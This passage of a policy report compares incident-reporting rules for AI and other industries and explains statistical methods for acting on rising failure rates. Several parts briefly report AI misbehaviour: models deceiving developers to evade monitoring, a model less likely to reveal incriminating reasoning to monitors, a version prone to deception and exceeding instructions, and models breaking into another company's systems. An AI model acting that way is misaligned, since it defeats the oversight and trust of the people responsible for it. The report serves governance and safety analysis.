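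It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise about hallucination. Neither of its frameworks lists hallucination among the risks it covers, and the company does not seem to have published an error rate above which it would not release a model. Its models became much more accurate after o3, which shows that OpenAI was working on the problem, but this doesn't show that a bad score could have delayed a release.

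This is some evidence that a measured failure rate received too little weight. The lack of a known cause does not seem to be the reason, because no launch limit seems to have followed when OpenAI's researchers published their general explanation of hallucination.

### The "causal link" in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a cause before an incident must be reported. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to a national authority immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

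Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a man with chest pain the lowest priority, and he suffers lasting heart damage while waiting. The ambulance service tells the provider on 1 March. On 4 March the provider's engineers confirm from the log that the system ranked the call last, but they cannot tell why. They have established a likely link between the system and the harm, so the report is due at once. If the log had been unclear, the report would still have been due by 16 March. The provider could have sent an incomplete report first and finished it later.

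The provider must therefore report sooner if it establishes a causal link, but it must still report if it can't establish one. It investigates after it has reported. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. NASA's Goddard centre similarly forbids staff to reconnect a cable after a failed test.

The wording does leave a gap. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider that sincerely believes its system played no part in an injury may decide that no serious incident has occurred, so the 15 days never begin.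 The maker of the Therac-25 dismissed the first Yakima injury this way, although it already knew of the Hamilton overdose.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation handles uncertainty about whether to report an incident better than the AI Act does. Under Article 87 of the regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether it must report an incident has to report it anyway, within the usual deadline. Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule.

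The Commission's draft guidance defines "incident or malfunctioning" broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the term can include misclassifications, unexpected behaviour and significant drops in accuracy. A drop in accuracy is a rise in the failure rate, so an unexplained rise could qualify as the malfunction. But the provider would have to report it under Article 73 only if it led to one of the serious harms.

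The European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance. The Act required it to do so by 2 August 2025, but the Commission took comments on a draft until 7 November that year. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 begins to apply on 2 August 2026. The article covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern those systems, in many cases until December 2027. Such a delay would leave Article 73 with little to cover in the meantime, even if its own start date did not change.

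### Incidents involving the most advanced models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55 to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

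The deadline for the first report is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories should analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, but they can file the first report before finishing this analysis. They should also describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. This is one of the few places where an AI developer has to give regulators something like a failure rate, although only after a serious incident.

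The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason a company might wait to report until it has a full and preferably harmless explanation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
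- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The report gives the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally, but it does not have to include a root cause.

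In the first three cases, a developer must link the model to the injury. The fourth doesn't require an injury. A developer that caught a model disabling its monitor would have to report it, even without knowing why the model did it, if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so the blackmail experiments and most red-team results would not qualify.

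SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The California State Assembly summarises it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident and happen in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon. Sixty deaths from wrong drug doses, spread over a year of separate conversations with a chatbot, would probably not count, even if the developer understood exactly why the model gave the wrong doses.

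### Crashes and defects

America's crash-reporting rule for automated vehicles is the simplest of these laws. NHTSA introduced it in 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. Under the conditions set out in PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a manufacturer or operator must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and it led to one of several listed outcomes, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag.

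NHTSA's crash-reporting rule applies whatever caused the crash. If a truck runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and someone goes to hospital, the operator must report it, even though its software was not at fault. NHTSA therefore receives many reports that provide little information about the safety of automated driving. But a company cannot avoid reporting by arguing that the other driver was at fault or that it has yet to find the cause.

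The rule requires reports only after a crash. It would not have required reports on Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026, because none involved a collision. Companies also do not have to report how many miles they have driven, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA narrowed the rule in 2025. Crashes of owners' cars with driver-assistance systems, which a person must still supervise, no longer have to be reported if the only listed outcome is that the car was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the regulator should have addressed underreporting instead. A cluster of unexplained tow-away crashes can be useful evidence of a fault, and it is now easier to miss.

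For half a century, American law has allowed the federal regulator of vehicle safety to act on an unexplained failure rate. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying an engineering or manufacturing fault. The court said significance depended on factors such as the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safe driving.

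### A rise in minor incidents

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is the only rule here that makes a change in a failure rate reportable by itself. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, but they do not have to explain it. The duty applies only if the increase is large enough to significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and has led or could lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

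Suppose the maker of an AI system that measures tumours on scans expects 0.3% of its measurements to be wrong but harmless. Over three months, the system gives 45 such measurements in 10,000 uses instead of 30. If the true rate were still 0.3%, the chance of seeing 45 or more would be less than 1%. If larger errors of the same kind could lead to the wrong treatment, the maker might have to report the increase before knowing its cause and before any patient had suffered serious harm.

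However, the manufacturer sets the baseline and chooses the statistical method and observation period in advance. If it had predicted an error rate of 0.5%, the same 45 errors would be fewer than expected. A pessimistic forecast would therefore make it easier to avoid a report, though it might also make the device harder to approve.

A rule like this would suit the coding agent well, because its developer would have to report a rise in wrong deletions from 0.3% to 0.45% of uses even if each one wasted only two hours of work. But the agent is not a medical device, and the AI Act has no general duty to report a trend. Makers of AI medical devices report most serious harms under the medical rules and use Article 73 of the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights.

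### From the written rule to its use

A written trigger does not show how often anyone acts on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google also relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic went somewhat further in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

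Rules about root causes are also incomplete. OpenAI's document for regulators describes containing an incident if necessary, investigating its root cause and then making longer-term changes to address that cause, but not what staff should do if they never find one. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's red-flag system covers that situation by requiring a manager to sign for the remaining risk when engineers doubt their repair. Without such a step, an AI company could leave an unexplained incident open indefinitely or quietly close it, and outsiders would not know which.

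California's law will be especially hard to assess. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will share their contents with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but readers will not be able to tell from it whether developers left out incidents they could not explain.

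The table below lists the written triggers and, separately, the evidence so far on how companies and regulators use them.

| Rule | Written trigger | Causal link required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Model may reach a dangerous capability | Pathway from capability to severe harm | OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure |
| OpenAI's 2025 promise on model behaviour | Poor test results or staff concerns | None | Alignment can block use; no known limit for hallucination |
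| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Periodic review of catastrophic risks | Scenario for each main risk | Anthropic raised a risk rating after partly explained incidents |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Model may reach a dangerous capability | Path from capability to severe harm | Mostly internal judgment |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm | Likely link between system and harm | Too early to judge |
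| EU code of practice | Serious harm or security breach | Model's involvement | Little public evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Link between model and harm, except for deception | Confidential; first summary due January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | Listed crash outcome with the system recently on | None | Complaints of underreporting |
| US vehicle defect law | Significant number of failures | None | Courts have accepted this since 1975 |
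| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Significant rise in minor incidents | None for the rise | Manufacturer sets the baseline |

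## How can a rise in failures be acted on before its cause is known?

Few of the laws and company policies apply to a rise in minor failures, but a developer can set its own rule that does. Factories, hospitals and drug regulators have long used methods that detect a rise without identifying its cause. Someone then has to decide what to do about the rise, and they can decide before the cause is known.

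### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a count over time and marks a line at which an investigation starts. Suppose the maker of the coding agent normally gets 20 complaints a day about lost files. If complaints arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The line is often set three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 complaints. If nothing is wrong, the count will reach that line about once in 372 days.

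This chart is good at catching a large jump. If complaints double to 40 a day, the alarm has an 85% chance of going off on the first day. But if they rise to 25, only 5% of days reach 34, and the alarm takes about 20 days on average. A long run of days in the high twenties is much stronger evidence than one such day, but the chart doesn't take this into account because it tests each day separately.

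A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the days together:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − K)

Here xₙ is the number of complaints on day n and K is a reference value. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets K halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should catch, which here gives 22.5. On average, a normal day then lowers the sum by 2.5 and a day at the higher level raises it by 2.5. The sum never goes below zero, because otherwise a month with few complaints could make it negative, and a later rise would have to cancel that before the alarm could sound.

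The table shows eight days after the level has risen to 25, with an alarm set at 18.

| Day | Complaints | Minus 22.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 29 | +6.5 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 22 | −0.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 26 | +3.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 24 | +1.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 28 | +5.5 | 21.0 (alarm) |

No single day came close to 34. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* defines the average run length as the expected number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. The cumulative sum figures below are approximate and are based on a sum of zero when the rise begins. Knoth's software, *pois.cusum.arl*, can calculate them more precisely.

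| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 complaints in one day | 372 days | 20 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 12 | 12 weeks | 5 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 18 | 1 year | 7 to 8 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 25 | 5 years | 10 days |

With a threshold of 18, the cumulative sum gives about as many false alarms as the simple chart but takes well under half as long to detect the rise.

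Real complaints are rarely independent, because one bad day at a large customer can produce a dozen of them. If this makes the variance twice what the calculation assumes, the simple chart will give a false alarm about every 37 days instead of every 372. A team should therefore set its threshold from its own past data. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this on a much smaller scale, using a cumulative sum to detect when a small model is going wrong partway through a maths problem. On one set of problems, a threshold of 11.4 gave false alarms on 3 of 62 healthy attempts, or 4.8%. On another set, it took a threshold of 47.7 to get a similar rate. The 4.8% is itself a rough estimate, since 3 in 62 is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 13.5%.

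No AI developer seems to have published the alarm rule it uses for complaints about its products. Anthropic twice found complaints about Claude hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, and these charts are designed to make that distinction. But when a fault affects only a tiny share of requests, the extra complaints can be too few for any chart to detect quickly.

### More complaints without more failures

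An alarm shows that complaints have risen, but the failure rate may not have. If customers use the agent 25% more, complaints will go from 20 to 25 a day with no change in the agent. Dividing complaints by sessions corrects for this, provided the new sessions resemble the old ones.

Suppose customers run 200,000 sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 leads to a complaint. Students then start using the agent and soon run a quarter of the sessions, while the total stays the same. Their sessions lead to complaints twice as often, perhaps because few of them keep backups. Complaints rise from 20 to 25 a day, although the agent works exactly as before and each established customer complains no more than before. The team can discover this by charting the two groups separately. But the team would be wrong to dismiss the rise, because lost files are now hurting more people.

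Complaint campaigns are harder to handle. A popular post about a deleted thesis might prompt hundreds of people to report losses from months ago. The team can count each customer once and record when each loss happened. It can also check a measure that a campaign is unlikely to change, such as how often customers restore a file within an hour of the agent deleting it. If that rate has risen too, the post does not explain the whole increase in reports. Publicity can also improve the data, since some customers may only now have learned that the agent was responsible for a missing file.

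Knowing which version a customer used is just as important. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). That may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for OpenAI. Running the same tasks on both versions would show whether the improvements reduced the failures, even if no one could explain the loops.

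A developer can also monitor a model without relying on complaints. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's responses to a set of prompts and measuring how far later responses have moved from it:

Dₜ = D(p̂ₜ, p̂₀)

Here p̂₀ is the stored distribution, p̂ₜ is the current one, and D measures the difference between them. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. The framework also allows comparison with the previous period, but a model that changes slightly every week could pass each comparison and still end up very different from the original. A large difference shows only that the responses have changed, so someone must still check whether they have become worse.

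Privacy rules may prevent a developer from reading the conversations behind a complaint. If its customers agree, the developer can still count file restorations without collecting file names or text. Customers can also examine their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of Claude Code covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). But heavy users who audit their own logs are not typical customers, so the failure rates they find may not apply to everyone else.

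### Screening reports with no denominator

Drug regulators often know how many reports they have received about a drug but not how many people took it. The proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, introduced for this situation, compares the make-up of the reports instead:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

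For the drug in question, a is the number of reports that mention a particular reaction and b is the number that do not. The numbers for all other drugs are c and d. AI incident databases have the same problem with denominators, so a database covering several coding agents could use the ratio in the same way:

| | Lost files | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent | a = 30 | b = 370 | 400 |
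| Other agents | c = 90 | d = 3,510 | 3,600 |

Lost files make up 7.5% of the reports about this agent, three times the 2.5% for the others. With 30 reports, the difference is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

A high ratio still does not prove that this agent loses more files. If its developer fixes an unrelated bug and complaints about other problems fall from 370 to 170, the ratio doubles to 6 even though customers have lost no more files than before. Publicity about one agent's deletions could also raise the ratio. And if every agent starts losing files more often, all the ratios may stay near 1, which would hide the rise. A high ratio is therefore a reason to ask the developer for its usage figures and to look at the reports, not to ban the agent.

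The method's record in medicine supports this use. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in British reports from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, which suggests that the ratio picks up real effects. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% (about 82 signals) needed further evaluation. The European Medicines Agency uses the suitably modest term "signal of disproportionate reporting" for a high ratio. It also studied whether screening by this ratio would have allowed earlier investigations, and how much extra work it would have created. AI developers should ask both questions about their own alarms.

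### What false alarms cost

One false alarm a year from a single chart is manageable. But a developer might run 50 charts, covering different failures, products and countries, and would then get about one false alarm a week. If two engineers spend three days on each, that takes 300 working days a year, more than one engineer's full-time job. Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 would cut this to about 60 days, but a real rise would be detected two or three days later. That seems worthwhile for a failure that wastes a couple of hours of customers' time.

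The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often real rises occur. If a real rise occurs once in five years and the chart gives a false alarm every year, about five alarms in six will be false. Engineers who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking the alarm seriously.

Stopping work at every alarm can do far more harm than looking into it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether monitors could spot AI training runs that were going to fail, using 100 failed and 200 healthy runs. With the monitors set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs, language models given the full context caught between 22% and 36% of the failures. If a laboratory has 100 runs and ten are going to fail, such a monitor would flag 18 healthy runs and only two to four failing ones. Cancelling every flagged run would do the laboratory a lot of damage, but the same alarm might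 be worthwhile if it only prompted an engineer to look for ten minutes.

Frequent small failures may also take staff away from severe but rare ones. A control chart is almost no help with a possible mass poisoning, because a developer cannot wait for a count to rise. To reduce this risk, a team can reserve some staff for severe dangers and investigate even a single event of that kind, whatever the charts show.

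### Staged release with a stopping rule

A developer can limit the damage from an unexpected failure by releasing a system to a few customers first. This works best if the developer decides beforehand what result would stop the release. Suppose the coding agent's first stage covers 10,000 uses. At the known rate of 0.3%, the developer expects 30 wrong deletions and commits to stopping at 45. The developer can apply this rule without knowing why the agent deletes files. The rule would stop the release by mistake about once in 160 times if the rate in use is 0.3%, and would stop it 98% of the time if the rate is 0.6%.

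Committing to a rule in advance prevents two mistakes. Without a rule, a team that sees 47 deletions can always find a reason to continue, such as "we do not yet know what this means." A team that checks the figures repeatedly can also stop because of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, a conventional 5% statistical test will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. The rule for the coding agent avoids this problem because it sets one limit for the whole stage.

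OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first, and ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These organisations were not a random sample of customers, so a good record among them would have been weak evidence about ordinary use. A few days is also a short time to notice a modest rise in failures. OpenAI does not seem to have published a failure rate at which it would have stopped the rollout.

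OpenAI did publish one comparison of rates from before the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can be made without knowing what causes the behaviour. But a flag is not a confirmed failure, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from bad behaviour that the monitors missed. Missed behaviour is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI's other alignment tests pointed in the same direction.

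Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for future versions while it worked on these problems. The public account gives the test results as the reason and mentions no cause for them, so a company can evidently withhold a major product on the basis of test results alone. But deception is an alarming failure, so the decision is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a less alarming one.

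After its problems with Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic said it would add gradual rollouts, a broader set of evaluations and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before going further. These measures would apply to any change that might make the model less capable. Anthropic does not appear to have published results from them yet.

The evaluations will need to be large as well as broad. If a change lowers a model's pass rate on coding tasks from 70% to 67%, Anthropic would need about 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Running many evaluations also produces false alarms. If a harmless change goes through 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a drop. The 3% drop that led Anthropic to withdraw its word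 limit appeared in only one evaluation, so it might have been noise, but acting at once was still reasonable because the limit was so easy to remove.

### When a rollback costs more than it saves

A rollback is worth considering as soon as a rise seems real, but it also removes the new version's improvements. Suppose a new version of the coding agent raises wrong deletions from 0.3% to 0.45% of sessions. In a month with a million sessions, that is 1,500 extra deletions. At two hours each, customers lose 3,000 hours.

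If the new version also saves customers a minute per session, they gain about 16,700 hours, over five times what rolling it back would save them. The break-even point is 11 seconds per session, so if the new version saves less than that, the developer should roll it back, even if nobody has found the cause.

The result reverses if the average deletion sets a user back by more than about 11 hours. The rollback is then worthwhile even though the new version saves a minute per session. Adding up hours also ignores who bears the loss, and saving a thousand people a minute each may not make up for one person's lost thesis. If there is only a 50% chance that the rise is real, the expected benefit of a rollback is halved.

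Limiting the damage may be better than either choice. Suppose the agent moves files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of erasing them. At 0.45%, the new version makes 4,500 wrong deletions a month, which would otherwise take up 9,000 hours. If customers notice 90% of them in time and need five minutes to restore a file, the total falls to about 1,240 hours. This saves more than twice as many hours as the rollback, because the old version also deleted files wrongly. Customers also keep the faster agent. The agent must not be able to empty the folder, or the same unknown fault could destroy the files in it.

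Some failures call for switching a system off, and a company can do this quickly only if it has prepared. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill would require AI companies to keep a way to switch off, suspend or throttle their models, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Throttling, which means limiting how much a model runs, is useful when the evidence is uncertain. Halving the agent's use for a week would halve the expected number of deletions while engineers checked whether the rise was real.

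Even with the recovery folder, customers would permanently lose about 450 files a month. A named person should accept that risk in writing, much as a project manager at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory signs for a red-flag failure. They could give the measured rate, acknowledge that the cause is unknown, and set a date and a failure count at which the acceptance expires. The same person should approve any change to the chart's baseline. If the team recalculates the baseline every month from recent data, a rise to 25 complaints a day will soon count as normal, and the alarm will stop even though nothing has improved.

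Approval from within the company may not be enough when outsiders face the risk. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but objects that the decision was made solely by a private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model. This objection is much stronger for a model that might deceive its users or attack other companies' computers than for one that sometimes deletes the wrong file.
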